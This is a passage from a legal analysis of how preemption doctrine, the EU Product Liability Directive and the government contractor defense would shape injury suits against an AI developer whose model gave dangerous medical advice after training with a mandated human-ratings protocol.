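- Anyone can petition the agency to change, suspend or cancel a registration, and can go to court if it refuses.

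These powers can correct a label for future buyers, but they don't help someone who is already ill. Kavanaugh accepted that result as fair because the alternative was to penalize a company retroactively for doing what the law had required.

Jackson thought the majority was giving up a useful source of information. Quoting *Bates*, the dissent described tort suits as a "catalyst" that encourages manufacturers to "keep abreast of all possible injuries" from their products. A company has a reason to look for dangers if it may have to pay for the ones it overlooks. The majority replied that the EPA "does not sit in an information-free silo".

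The EPA had repeatedly studied whether glyphosate causes cancer, so glyphosate is a poor test of this disagreement. The dissent's concern is more serious where a regulator depends on the company to learn that a problem exists. A duty to report harmful effects covers only what the company already knows, and the agency has to suspect something before it can ask for more. In the human-ratings example, a reporting duty like FIFRA's would cover injuries from the old method but might not cover what the engineers know about a better one. Plaintiffs could uncover that knowledge in a lawsuit by demanding internal documents. But Ramakrishnan notes that liability can also discourage a company from looking for risks, so the dissent's argument does not hold in every case.

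Outdated requirements would also be a bigger problem for AI than for pesticides. In the example, the required method falls behind within three years. A regulator with the EPA's powers could act before its 15-year deadline, but the majority's reasoning would apply even if it didn't. A pesticide label displaces state law until the agency changes it, however old the label is.

### Claims that survive

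A company that violates a federal requirement can still face a state lawsuit. Lawyers call this a parallel claim because it enforces only what federal law already requires. The Court explained in *Lohr* that damages for violating a federal rule do not add to the rule but give manufacturers "another reason" to follow it. State law may also require the plaintiff to prove something extra, such as negligence. That makes the state duty narrower than the federal one, which is not a ground for preemption.

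For a device with premarket approval, the usual parallel claim is that the company did not build the device as the FDA had approved it. The Riegels made such a claim, alleging that Medtronic had been negligent in failing to meet federal manufacturing standards. The trial court allowed the claim but later ruled for Medtronic on it before trial. The Riegels told the Supreme Court that the rest of their suit was parallel too, but the justices declined to consider this argument because the Riegels had not made it in the appeals court.

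After *Durnell*, if an agency has applied a general federal duty to a product and reached a specific decision, a plaintiff's parallel claim must now rest on that decision rather than on the general duty. For example, someone could still sue Monsanto for leaving out a warning that was on the approved label.

In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Court held that plaintiffs also cannot sue on the ground that a company obtained its approval by deceiving the agency. The FDA had rejected two applications from AcroMed to sell bone screws for spinal surgery. With the help of a consultant, Buckman, AcroMed then split the device into parts and applied to sell them for use in arm and leg bones. The FDA agreed in 1986. Surgeons used the screws in spines, and patients brought about 2,300 suits. Many alleged that the companies had lied about the intended use and that the FDA would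 not have cleared the screws otherwise.

The Court held that federal law displaced these claims, even though the preemption clause did not mention fraud. It reasoned that federal law governs the relationship between an agency and the companies it regulates from beginning to end. The FDA can punish fraud itself, with measures ranging from civil penalties to criminal prosecution, or respond mildly when that suits its goals. The Court also reasoned that if juries in 50 states could second-guess what a company told the FDA, applicants might flood the agency with documents it did not want.

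Under *Buckman*, a plaintiff cannot attack an approval by proving that the company misled the regulator. The approval still blocks the ordinary claim, and only the agency can act on the deception. The Court added that not every violation of the FDA's statute will support a state claim, so a plaintiff has to show a breach of a federal requirement that is also a breach of a traditional tort duty, such as the duty to make a product carefully.

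### The human-ratings example under two laws

Suppose Congress regulates the training of AI models and adds a clause, modeled on the one for medical devices, that bars states from imposing training requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. An injured user's chances of successfully suing the developer would then depend mainly on how the federal government checks the training.

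**The regulator approves each method.** Each developer submits its training protocol and test results to a federal agency. The agency weighs the protocol's risks and benefits, approves it, and forbids changes without permission. This closely resembles premarket approval, and *Riegel* would probably defeat both the negligence claim and the design claim, because both would require the developer to use a method the agency had not approved. The newer method's advantages, and the engineers' knowledge of it, would not change the result. The user could petition the agency to withdraw its approval, but withdrawal would not compensate the user for medical bills.

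The claim for failure to warn might survive, because the clause covers only training. In *Bates*, the Court let the farmers pursue design claims because the clause there covered only labels, and the same reasoning should allow a warning claim here. If Congress instead copied the device clause in full, covering anything related to a model's safety, and the agency also approved what developers tell users, the user would probably lose this claim too.

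The user could also bring a parallel claim if the developer had departed from the approved protocol, for example by hiring half as many raters as it required or giving them different instructions. The user would still have to prove that the departure caused the bad medical advice, which is at least as hard as proving that a newer method would have prevented it. If the developer had followed the protocol but hidden bad test results from the agency, *Buckman* would probably bar a suit based on the concealment.

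**Developers certify themselves.** Under the other version, the law requires developers to use an adequate oversight method, and each one files a statement that it has done so. The agency keeps the statements but does not evaluate the methods. This check is even weaker than the 20-hour review in *Lohr*. Because the agency has not decided that any particular method is safe, the user's claims do not contradict a federal decision. All three claims could proceed, and the jury could weigh the developer's statement as evidence.

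Self-certification would not always protect the user's claim, however, because a rule as detailed as the one in the original example can displace state law even if nobody checks for compliance. In an example from *Bates*, an EPA regulation requiring the word "CAUTION" on a label would block a claim that the label should have read "DANGER". In the same way, the training rule would block a claim that the developer should have hired more raters than the rule specified.

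It is harder to say whether a detailed rule would block the claim about the newer method. The developer would cite footnote 5 and argue that any further method is "in addition to" what federal law requires. The user would answer that the EPA had studied glyphosate and cancer, whereas the AI agency could not have studied a method that did not exist when it wrote the rule. The wording of the clause supports the developer, but the user's reply fits better with the reasons the Court has given for deferring to regulators. No decision so far settles which argument should prevail.

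An approval law would thus give developers much stronger protection than a self-certification law, but they would have to show the agency their methods and wait for permission to improve them. Thomas warned in *Durnell* that this kind of system favors large companies, because small competitors may be unable to afford the studies that approval requires.

### Why the wording of the statute matters

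Express preemption applies only if Congress writes a preemption clause. Congress put one in the device law but not in the older provisions on drugs, although Ginsburg noted in *Riegel* that the FDA reviews new prescription drugs at least as rigorously as devices. When *Riegel* was decided, patients injured by drugs had been suing for decades, and courts had overwhelmingly held that FDA approval did not block their claims. Later drug cases concern conflict preemption, which does not need a clause.

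Lawyers for manufacturers have already read the Roundup decision broadly. The law firm Dechert, for example, reads it as applying to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, but each of those products is covered by its own preemption clause. *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling in Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, ties the holding more closely to FIFRA's clause and to warnings that the EPA had determined were unnecessary. The narrower reading is safer for AI, because a developer could not use *Durnell* to argue for express preemption under a federal AI training law that had no preemption clause.

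If Congress writes a preemption clause, small differences in wording could decide whether injured users can sue. A ban on state requirements "different from" federal ones might still allow a state duty to do more, but Durnell lost because the clause in that case also barred requirements "in addition to" federal ones. A clause about training would preempt fewer claims than one about safety. Congress can also let an agency grant exceptions, as it did for medical devices, but by 1996 the FDA had used that power only 22 times, each time for a state rule about selling hearing aids. The surest way to preserve injury suits is a savings clause, which states that a federal law leaves certain state laws or lawsuits in place, although courts have sometimes found preemption despite one.

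## Conflict preemption in drug and car cases

Federal law can block an injury claim even if Congress never wrote a preemption clause that covers it. Lawyers call this conflict preemption, and courts infer it in two situations. One is impossibility, where the company could not have obeyed both federal and state law. The other is obstruction, where the company could have obeyed both, but the state claim would interfere with a goal of Congress or a federal agency.

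The main impossibility cases concern prescription drugs and depend on whether the company could have taken the safer step without asking the FDA first. The main obstruction cases concern cars. If Congress regulated AI training without a preemption clause, developers could try arguing both impossibility and obstruction.

### A label that the company could change

In April 2000, Diana Levine, a professional musician in Vermont, went to a clinic with a migraine and received Phenergan, an antinausea drug made by Wyeth. A physician assistant injected it directly into a vein, a method called IV push. Some of the drug entered an artery, where it causes gangrene, and doctors amputated Levine's right hand and then her forearm. An IV drip would have removed almost all of this risk. Phenergan's label warned of gangrene and amputation but had no specific warning about IV push. A jury found the label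 inadequate and set the damages at $7.4 million.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth argued that it could not have added a stronger warning because the FDA had approved the exact text of the label. The US Supreme Court rejected this argument 6 to 3. Drug companies usually need approval before they change a label, but an FDA regulation lets them add or strengthen a warning as soon as they apply, without waiting for approval. Under a 2008 amendment, they need "newly acquired information", which can be a new analysis of old data. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations after Phenergan injections, and Wyeth had known of the first since 1967. The company could have analyzed those cases and strengthened the label on its own.

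The FDA might later have rejected the new warning, but the Court held that this possibility supports a preemption defense only if there is "clear evidence" that the agency would have done so. Wyeth had none. It had never sent the FDA an analysis of the dangers of IV push, and the trial judge found that neither the company nor the agency had given the question more than "passing attention".

Wyeth also argued that jury verdicts would obstruct Congress's goal of having an expert agency decide what drug labels say. The FDA had taken a similar position in 2006, when it wrote in the preamble to a regulation that federal labeling law sets both a "floor" and a "ceiling". The Court gave this statement no weight, because the FDA had issued it without inviting comment and had held the opposite view for decades. The Court also thought, as the dissenters in *Durnell* later did, that lawsuits help regulators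 by revealing dangers, since the FDA has limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs.

Justice Breyer joined the opinion but added that the FDA might be able to set a ceiling by adopting a specific regulation. If that is right, an AI agency could block some injury suits even without a preemption clause from Congress, but it would have to do so through a regulation rather than a statement in a preamble.

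### A label that the company had to copy

Two years later, in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the Court ruled for the manufacturers because they made generic drugs. Doctors had prescribed Reglan, a brand-name drug for digestive problems, to Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy, but their pharmacists supplied generic versions. Both women took the drug for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. Studies cited by the Court found that up to 29 percent of patients who take the drug for that long develop the disorder. The women claimed that the manufacturers knew or should have known that their labels understated the risk.

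A company can sell a generic drug without repeating the brand-name maker's clinical trials, but its label must always match the brand-name label. The FDA told the Court that a generic maker therefore could not strengthen a warning on its own or send doctors letters with new warnings. The maker could only tell the FDA that the label needed to change. If the agency agreed, it would work with the brand-name maker on a new label for both versions.

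Mensing and Demahy argued that the generic makers could not claim impossibility when they had never asked the FDA for a stronger label. The Court rejected this argument 5 to 4. Justice Thomas wrote that the question is whether the company could "independently do under federal law what state law requires of it". A company cannot do so if it first needs an agency to exercise its judgment and grant permission, even if the agency would probably have agreed. Thomas reasoned that otherwise hardly any conflict would count as impossibility, since a company can always ask an agency to rewrite its rules or Congress to amend a statute.

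The majority conceded that the outcome "makes little sense" from the perspective of the two women, who could have sued under *Wyeth* if their pharmacists had given them Reglan. Justice Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that generics made up 75 percent of the prescription drugs dispensed in the country. Brand-name makers often leave the market once generics arrive, and then no company selling the drug has to fear a lawsuit over its warnings. Sotomayor would have required the generic makers to prove that the FDA would have turned them down.

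### Design claims and the option to stop selling

The Court extended this protection to design claims in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013). In December 2004, Karen Bartlett's doctor prescribed a painkiller, and her pharmacist dispensed a generic version, sulindac. She had a rare reaction that left more than 60 percent of her skin burned off or covered in open wounds. She spent months in a medically induced coma and is now nearly blind. A jury found that the drug's design was defective and awarded her more than $21 million.

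New Hampshire law required Mutual to make sure its drug was not unreasonably dangerous. A company can do that by changing the product or by warning people about it. Mutual could not change the product, because a generic drug must have the same active ingredient as the original, and sulindac is a single molecule. Under *Mensing*, a generic maker cannot change the warning either. State law therefore required Mutual to do what federal law prohibited, and the Court held, 5 to 4, that federal law preempted the claim.

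The appeals court had thought the company could obey both laws by no longer selling sulindac. The Supreme Court replied that a company can avoid any conflict by leaving the market, so this reasoning would make impossibility preemption "all but meaningless".

If the training rule is an exact standard, these two decisions weaken the injured user's case in the human-ratings example. The user can't argue that the developer should have switched methods, because that would have been illegal. The user's remaining arguments are that the developer should have asked the regulator for permission or should not have released the model. The Supreme Court rejected similar arguments as answers to preemption, the first in *Mensing* and the second in *Bartlett*.

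Federal law requires a company to withdraw even an approved drug if it is dangerous when used as directed. In Bartlett's case, the Court did not decide whether a state claim that matches this duty would survive preemption. The parties agreed that such a claim would need significant new scientific information that the FDA had not seen. If an AI law included a similar duty to withdraw dangerous models, an injured user might be able to rely on that duty.

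### Proof that the regulator would have refused

A company that can act without a regulator's permission can still try to prove that the regulator would have overruled it. The Supreme Court explained what the company has to show in *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019). More than 500 people who had taken Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug, sued Merck after suffering a rare type of thigh fracture.

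Merck's scientists had discussed a theoretical risk of such fractures before the drug went on sale in 1995. Evidence accumulated afterward, and one doctor reported that hospital staff had started calling the injury the "Fosamax Fracture". In 2008 Merck asked the FDA to approve new label text. The agency let Merck list the fractures among the drug's adverse reactions but rejected a longer warning that described them as "stress fractures", a term that usually means minor cracks. It invited Merck to revise and resubmit the application. Merck withdrew it instead, and the label had no full warning until the FDA ordered one in 2011.

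Merck argued that the 2008 rejection proved that the FDA would have refused any warning about thigh fractures. The Court held that a manufacturer making this argument must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning that state law required, and that the FDA then told it that it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the manufacturer has shown this, and the FDA's answer counts only if the agency was using authority that Congress had given it. Since companies can normally add a warning while they wait for the FDA's decision, the Court expected that few could prove a conflict.

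The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Merck met the test. Dechert reports that the trial court then ruled for Merck, but the federal appeals court in Philadelphia reversed in 2024, holding that the record must make the impossibility "abundantly clear". According to Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test*, the appeals court found the FDA's letter ambiguous because the agency might have doubted the science or only objected to the words "stress fractures". The court said that in a close case it had to choose the reading that disfavors preemption. Merck (2025) complained in its petition to the Supreme Court that this approach excluded other evidence, including what the FDA said at the time and later told the courts. Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Won't Review Fosamax MDL Ruling On Preemption* (2025) reports that the justices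 declined to hear the case in June 2025, which left the ruling in place for 1,046 suits.

The drug cases therefore treat companies differently depending on what they could do without the FDA's permission. To use this defense, a brand-name maker must fully explain the danger to the FDA and receive a clear refusal, while a generic maker has the defense without ever contacting the agency.

### Airbags and the purpose of a choice

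Obstruction cases are harder to predict because a court has to work out what the regulator was trying to accomplish. In these cases, a lawsuit can be preempted even if the statute has a savings clause.

In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a woman injured in a Honda Accord sued Honda with her parents, claiming it was negligent not to install a driver's airbag. The federal car safety statute had a preemption clause, but also a savings clause, under which compliance with a federal safety standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Common law is law made by judges, and it includes most tort law.

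The Court considered the savings clause in two steps:

1. **The preemption clause.** The savings clause assumes that some tort suits survive, so the preemption clause cannot cover them all. The Court read it as leaving tort suits alone, which preserves claims that a car should have been safer than a federal minimum standard required.
2. **Conflict preemption.** The Court saw nothing in the savings clause to protect suits that actually conflict with a federal regulation. It read the words as ruling out only the defense that compliance automatically exempts a company from state law.

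The savings clause prevented a compliance defense but did not affect conflict preemption. The Court then had to decide whether the family's claim conflicted with the federal rule.

Honda could have obeyed both laws, because the federal rule allowed airbags. But the Department of Transportation had deliberately chosen not to require them in every car. As the Court later summarized the rule in *Wyeth*, the department wanted manufacturers to introduce a mix of passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic seat belts, which protect people without their having to do anything. The department hoped that introducing different devices gradually would encourage better technology and help the public accept it. A state-law duty to install airbags would have worked against that mix, so the Court held that federal law preempted the claim.

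The Court reached the opposite result in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011), although the rule again offered manufacturers a choice. Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 collision in a 1993 Mazda minivan, where her rear aisle seat had only a lap belt. The 1989 version of the federal standard required lap-and-shoulder belts in the outer rear seats but let companies install either type in the inner ones. Her family argued that Mazda should have chosen the safer belt, and Mazda answered that such a suit would take away the choice the government had given it.

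All eight justices who took part ruled for the family. Breyer, who also wrote *Geier*, explained that a choice allowed by a regulation has preemptive force only if preserving that choice was a significant objective of the regulation. In *Geier*, the department had wanted a mix of devices to improve the technology and win public acceptance. It had no such reason for allowing lap belts, and had declined to require the better belt mainly because of its cost. Most safety rules take cost into account, so if that were enough for preemption, nearly every federal minimum would also become a maximum. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the federal government had told the Court the suit should proceed.

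Regulators' opinions carry some weight in these cases, but a new administration cannot block lawsuits just by announcing that they obstruct its work. In *Wyeth*, the Court explained that its decision in *Geier* had relied on a formal rule and the department's reasoning at the time of adoption, and had used the government's later explanation only as further support. Justice Thomas would abandon this type of preemption altogether. In a separate opinion in *Wyeth*, he objected that judges were striking down state laws because of broad federal goals that appear nowhere in the text of a statute. The Court has not adopted his view, but his opinion gives injured plaintiffs another argument.

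### The human-ratings example under three rules

Suppose Congress regulates AI training without a preemption clause, or with a savings clause like the one for cars. As before, the developer keeps following the required protocol after a safer method appears. The table compares three ways of writing the rule.

| Type of rule | Could the developer have used the newer method without permission? | Likely result for the negligence and design claims |
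|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Yes, in addition to the required one | They go ahead |
| Menu of permitted methods | Only if the newer method is on it | If it is, the result depends on why the agency offered a choice. If not, federal law blocks them |
| Exact standard | No | Federal law blocks them |

Preemption gives the developer little protection if the rule sets only a minimum standard. The developer could have added the newer method on its own, as Wyeth could have added a warning, so it could have obeyed both laws. If the agency had the power to veto additions, the developer could try to prove that the agency would have vetoed this one. Under *Albrecht*, it would have to show that it gave the agency its full evidence of the old method's faults and that the agency clearly refused the addition. A letter asking for more data would probably not be enough. The developer could still show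 the jury that it complied, but only as evidence of care.

Some safer methods might replace training on human ratings instead of adding to it. If the rule still requires the full human-ratings protocol and a developer cannot use both methods together, the rule in practice sets an exact requirement, even if its drafters called it a minimum. An injured user would therefore do better to argue that the developer should have taken an extra step, such as further training or testing after the required protocol.

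A preemption clause would make the greatest difference here. Without one, a claim of impossibility usually fails because the developer is free to do more than the federal minimum. A clause like the one in *Durnell* might still preempt a state duty to exceed that minimum, as a requirement "in addition to" federal law.

The analysis is more complicated if the agency lets developers train on human ratings, on another AI system's ratings or with the newer method, and this developer chooses human ratings. It could lawfully have chosen the newer method, so it cannot claim impossibility. Its best argument is that the agency wanted developers to use different methods, perhaps because a hidden flaw in a shared method would affect every model at once. If the agency gave that reason when it adopted the rule, the case would resemble *Geier*, and a court might well block the claim. If the agency allowed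 human ratings only because they were cheaper for small companies, the case would be closer to *Williamson*, and the user could sue.

That version assumes that the newer method is already on the menu. In the original example, researchers develop it only after the rule is in force. A closed menu written three years earlier could not include it, so the developer would need the agency's permission to use it. A closed menu therefore works like an exact standard for any method invented later. The agency could avoid this by letting developers use any method that performs at least as well as the listed ones, provided that developers can judge the method's performance themselves, without waiting for approval.

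The exact standard protects the developer most. Under *Mensing* and *Bartlett*, federal law would probably block the negligence and design claims to the extent that they depend on the choice of training method. The developer would not need to show that it had asked for permission, that the agency had studied the newer method or that the old one was still reasonable. Even without a preemption clause, this is nearly as much protection as a company gets from premarket approval under *Riegel*.

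The same rule also forbids the developer to improve its training until the regulator agrees. Users get a model trained with the older method, and those it injures cannot recover damages for the use of that method. In the drug market, a brand-name maker that is still selling its product can at least be sued over the label that generic makers copy. If every AI developer had to follow the same protocol, no developer could be sued over it in this way. The agency would be mainly responsible for noticing that the protocol was out of date, but it would usually know less about the alternatives than the developers.

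If an exact standard let developers adopt an improvement as soon as they applied for approval, as drug companies can with warnings, *Wyeth* would be the closer precedent and the claims could probably go ahead.

Even an exact standard for training would leave the user some claims. Generic drug makers escaped liability for their warnings because federal law fixed the text of their labels. A training rule leaves the developer free to warn users, so the failure-to-warn claim should survive. Part of the design claim might also survive in a state like New Hampshire, where an adequate warning can keep a product from being unreasonably dangerous. The user would still have to prove that a better warning would have prevented the injury. Bartlett lost her own warning claim on this point before trial because her doctor admitted that he had not read the label.

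## Defenses for defects that the law itself required

Some laws give a company a defense only if obeying a legal requirement made its product dangerous. This defense is much narrower than a general compliance defense. A carmaker that installs exactly the headlights the law requires can use it if those headlights dazzle another driver, but not if the car's brakes fail. The defense resembles impossibility preemption, except that the court asks what caused the defect, not whether federal and state law conflict.

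The European Union's product liability law includes this defense. American courts apply a version of it to companies that build equipment for the federal government.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. It defines "product" to include software, so European courts will mostly not have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

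An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and the loss of property or personal data. It does not include purely financial losses, such as money lost by following bad investment advice.

Proving a defect in a complicated product is difficult, so under Article 10 a court must presume one in any of these situations:

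- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has a duty to hand over.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement that was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. This is close to what Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

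The last situation can also lead a court to presume that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer escapes liability for a defective product if it proves one of the exemptions in Article 11. Of the two most relevant here, one applies if the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". The other, often called the development risk defense, applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

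The development risk defense depends on the "objective" state of knowledge, so a developer is not excused by having failed to read the research. The relevant period also includes the time the manufacturer controls the product, and a manufacturer that can still supply updates has control. If researchers discover a weakness a year after release, a developer that runs the model on its own servers therefore probably cannot rely on the weakness having been unknown at release.

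### How many countries have adopted it

A directive takes effect through national laws, which the 27 member states must have in force by December 9, 2026. Many will probably be late. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), three countries (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished with less than four months to go. Twelve others had draft legislation, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no known public progress.

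Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, later passed a new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company and will have to rely on the older national law for the time being.

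National laws will also differ somewhat, because member states may remove the development risk defense under certain conditions. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do without it, while Germany keeps it for most products. The Directive does not let member states remove the defense for defects that the law itself required.

### Why conformity with the AI Act is not a defense

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies develop, document and sell AI systems. The Directive provides very little protection from lawsuits to developers that conform to the Act.

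Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or the safety that the law requires. Conformity with the AI Act can satisfy only the second test. A model that follows every rule in the Act can still fail the first, for instance by giving medical advice that is more dangerous than any reasonable user would expect. The court must take relevant safety requirements into account, so conformity counts as evidence, much as it does in American negligence cases. Breaking a requirement again matters more than meeting one, because a breach can create a presumption of defect, while compliance creates no presumption of safety.

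The exemption for defects caused by complying with legal requirements rarely helps developers, because the AI Act does not prescribe a training method. If a developer must manage a risk and chooses a poor way of doing so, the defect comes from its own choice.

The same is true of harmonized standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A developer that follows one is presumed to meet the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers. But the developer can meet the Act in some other way, so it is hard to argue that the law required a flaw in the standard. The argument would be stronger if regulators in practice accepted only compliance with the standard.

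A member state that wanted to protect AI developers could not simply add a broader exemption. Article 3 forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than the Directive's unless the Directive allows them, and Article 15 forbids national laws that limit a manufacturer's liability toward the injured person. These restrictions do not apply to claims outside the Directive, such as an ordinary negligence suit over a financial loss, where national law decides how much compliance matters.

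The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules. Arba Kokalari, a center-right Swedish member, answered that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. However, the Act gives injured people no right to damages. The Directive does, but a developer is not liable under it for a model that it never placed on the market or put into service, which may exclude some harm from models that are still being tested. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover testing and development.

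### The government contractor defense

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a product that the government had ordered for itself. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, crashed off the coast of Virginia during a training exercise in April 1983. He survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, claiming that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward, so water pressure held it shut underwater, and because other equipment blocked the handle. The jury awarded $725,000.

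By 5 to 4, the Court held that federal law can displace such a claim even though Congress had passed no statute protecting contractors. Justice Scalia reasoned that if contractors had to pay for designs the government chose, they would either refuse to build them or raise their prices. A manufacturer of military equipment therefore has a defense to a design claim if three conditions hold:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
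2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The Court sent the case back because it was unclear whether the appeals court had decided the facts itself instead of leaving them to a jury.

The specifications must be precise because the defense protects choices that the government made. The opinion gives two examples in which the government did not choose the feature that caused the injury. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still add a safety feature that state law requires, so its duties under the contract and state law do not conflict. If an official orders a stock helicopter by its model number, the government has no significant interest in which way the hatch opens.

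The Court refused to extend this protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, decided in April 2026. A Taliban operative who worked for Fluor, a military contractor, had carried out a suicide bombing at an American base in Afghanistan. Winston Hencely, an injured soldier, claimed that Fluor had supervised the man negligently. The law firm Bracewell (2026) reports that the justices ruled 6 to 3 for Hencely. Although Fluor was working for the government in a war zone, federal law did not block the claims, because the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct that Hencely was suing over (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Hencely v. Fluor Corp. et al*, 2026).

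*Boyle* would directly help an AI developer only in a case about a model built to the government's order, most clearly one for the military, because a rule for models sold to the public is regulation rather than procurement. But a legislature could copy *Boyle*'s three conditions into an AI law, and the third would be the most useful.

### What the warning condition does to incentives

Without the third condition, a supplier that discovered a danger would have an incentive to keep quiet. It could lose the contract by telling the government, and the first two conditions would already protect it from lawsuits if it said nothing.

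Suppose a warning carries a 20 percent chance of losing a contract worth $10 million in profit, for an expected cost of $2 million. Suppose also that the danger will lead to $5 million in damages if nobody fixes it. Without a warning condition, the supplier saves $2 million by staying silent. Adding the condition exposes a silent supplier to the $5 million in damages, so it has a financial reason to warn.

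A warning condition works only if injured people can find out what the supplier knew. If they have only a 30 percent chance of proving it, silence costs the supplier an expected $1.5 million, and it is again more profitable to hide the danger than to warn of it. The condition therefore depends on access to internal documents or on employees willing to report what they have seen.

The condition also covers only dangers that the supplier knows about. A company that never runs a test has nothing to disclose, so the condition encourages companies to disclose known dangers but not to look for new ones. The European development risk defense avoids this problem because it depends on what anyone could have discovered. But the European exemption for legal requirements has no warning condition. Under its text, a manufacturer could know that a required design was dangerous, tell no one in government,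 and keep the exemption.

A company can also keep the preemption defenses in *Mensing* and *Buckman* even if it stayed silent or misled the FDA. The defense in *Boyle*, by contrast, requires the company to be honest with the government, and an injured person can defeat it by showing that the company did not disclose a danger it knew about.

### The human-ratings example under both defenses

Suppose the training rule in the human-ratings example is an exact standard, and the developer followed it. Under the Directive, the injured user would first have to show that the model was defective. Pointing to the newer training method would not be enough by itself, since under Article 7 a product is not defective solely because a better one exists. It would be stronger to argue that a model giving such dangerous advice so confidently is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

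The developer would then argue that the rule caused the defect. Raters following the required instructions preferred confident answers, and the required training made the model more confident. The user would reply that nothing stopped the developer from testing the model's medical answers before release or adding a filter to catch dangerous ones.

Whether this reply succeeds depends on what "due to compliance" means. Read broadly, the phrase covers any defect that the required step contributed to, while a narrow reading covers only defects that a developer could not have avoided while obeying the law. The Directive does not define the phrase, but the narrow reading makes more sense. The broad reading would excuse a developer whenever the required ratings contributed to the harm, even if the law set only a minimum standard, which would turn the exemption into something close to a general compliance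 defense.

The table assumes the narrow reading, and assumes that a legislature has copied the conditions from *Boyle* into the training law.

| What would have prevented the bad advice | European exemption | Conditions from *Boyle* |
|---|---|---|
| Only a change to the required protocol | Probably protects the developer | Protect the developer if it told the agency about dangers that only it knew of |
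| An extra step that the rule allowed, such as testing medical answers | Probably does not protect it | Probably do not protect it, because the agency left that step open |
| A better choice in a part of training that the rule did not cover, such as the medical texts used | Does not protect it | Do not protect it |

The development risk defense would not protect the developer in any row, because its engineers knew about the old method's weakness while the developer still controlled the model.

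The warning condition matters only in the first row, where it requires the developer to disclose only the dangers that the agency does not already know about. In the example, the whole field knows about the newer method, so the agency may already know why the old one is worse. The developer would still have to report anything it had learned privately, such as internal tests showing how often its model made confident medical errors. If it did so and the agency kept the rule anyway, the agency would be responsible for that choice.

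### Why the cause would be hard to prove

In *Boyle*, anyone could see which way the hatch opened and check whether the specifications called for it. A trained model has no equivalent part. Its behavior comes from its initial training text, the required ratings, any further training, and the instructions it receives in use. Each stage of training adjusts the same weights, so an expert cannot identify particular weights as the ones the law required.

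An expert would instead have to compare how several versions of the model, each trained differently, answer the same medical question. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the results are as follows:

- The model as released gives the dangerous answer 20 percent of the time.
- A version trained without the required ratings gives it 4 percent of the time.
- A version trained with the ratings, and then corrected after medical testing, gives it 2 percent of the time.

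The developer can argue that the ratings caused about 80 percent of the dangerous answers, because the rate falls from 20 to 4 without them. The user can argue that testing would have prevented about 90 percent, because the rate falls from 20 to 2 with it. Both are right, because the harm needed both the required ratings and the missing test. A court therefore could not determine which of the two to hold responsible even from a perfect experiment. It would need to apply the narrow or the broad reading.

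Real experiments would be far from perfect. A model trained without the ratings might barely work as a chatbot, so the expert would have to replace them with some other training, and the result would depend on the replacement. The figure for testing is also uncertain, because a test does not itself change a model. Testing would have helped only if the developer had asked a question similar to the user's, recognized that the answer was wrong, and found a correction that worked without causing new errors. Those steps look easier now that we know which answer caused the injury than they would have been before release.

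The evidence will often be inconclusive, so the result may depend on who has to prove what. In an American negligence suit, the user normally loses if nobody can show whether a safer method would have prevented the injury. Under the Directive, the user may benefit from a presumption, and the developer must prove that the legal requirement caused the defect. If nobody can tell whether the defect came from the ratings or from something else, the exemption fails and the developer is liable.

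That gives developers a reason to keep evidence, such as a copy of the model saved just before the required ratings stage. An expert could compare the copy's answers with those of the finished model, at much lower cost than training a new model. The comparison might show that the ratings made the model worse, which would support the exemption, or that the model already gave the dangerous answers before the ratings began.

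## Laws and bills that give AI developers a compliance defense

A legislature can also protect companies that meet certain conditions from liability, even if the law did not require the defect that made their products dangerous. This protection can be much broader than a defense that covers only legally required defects.

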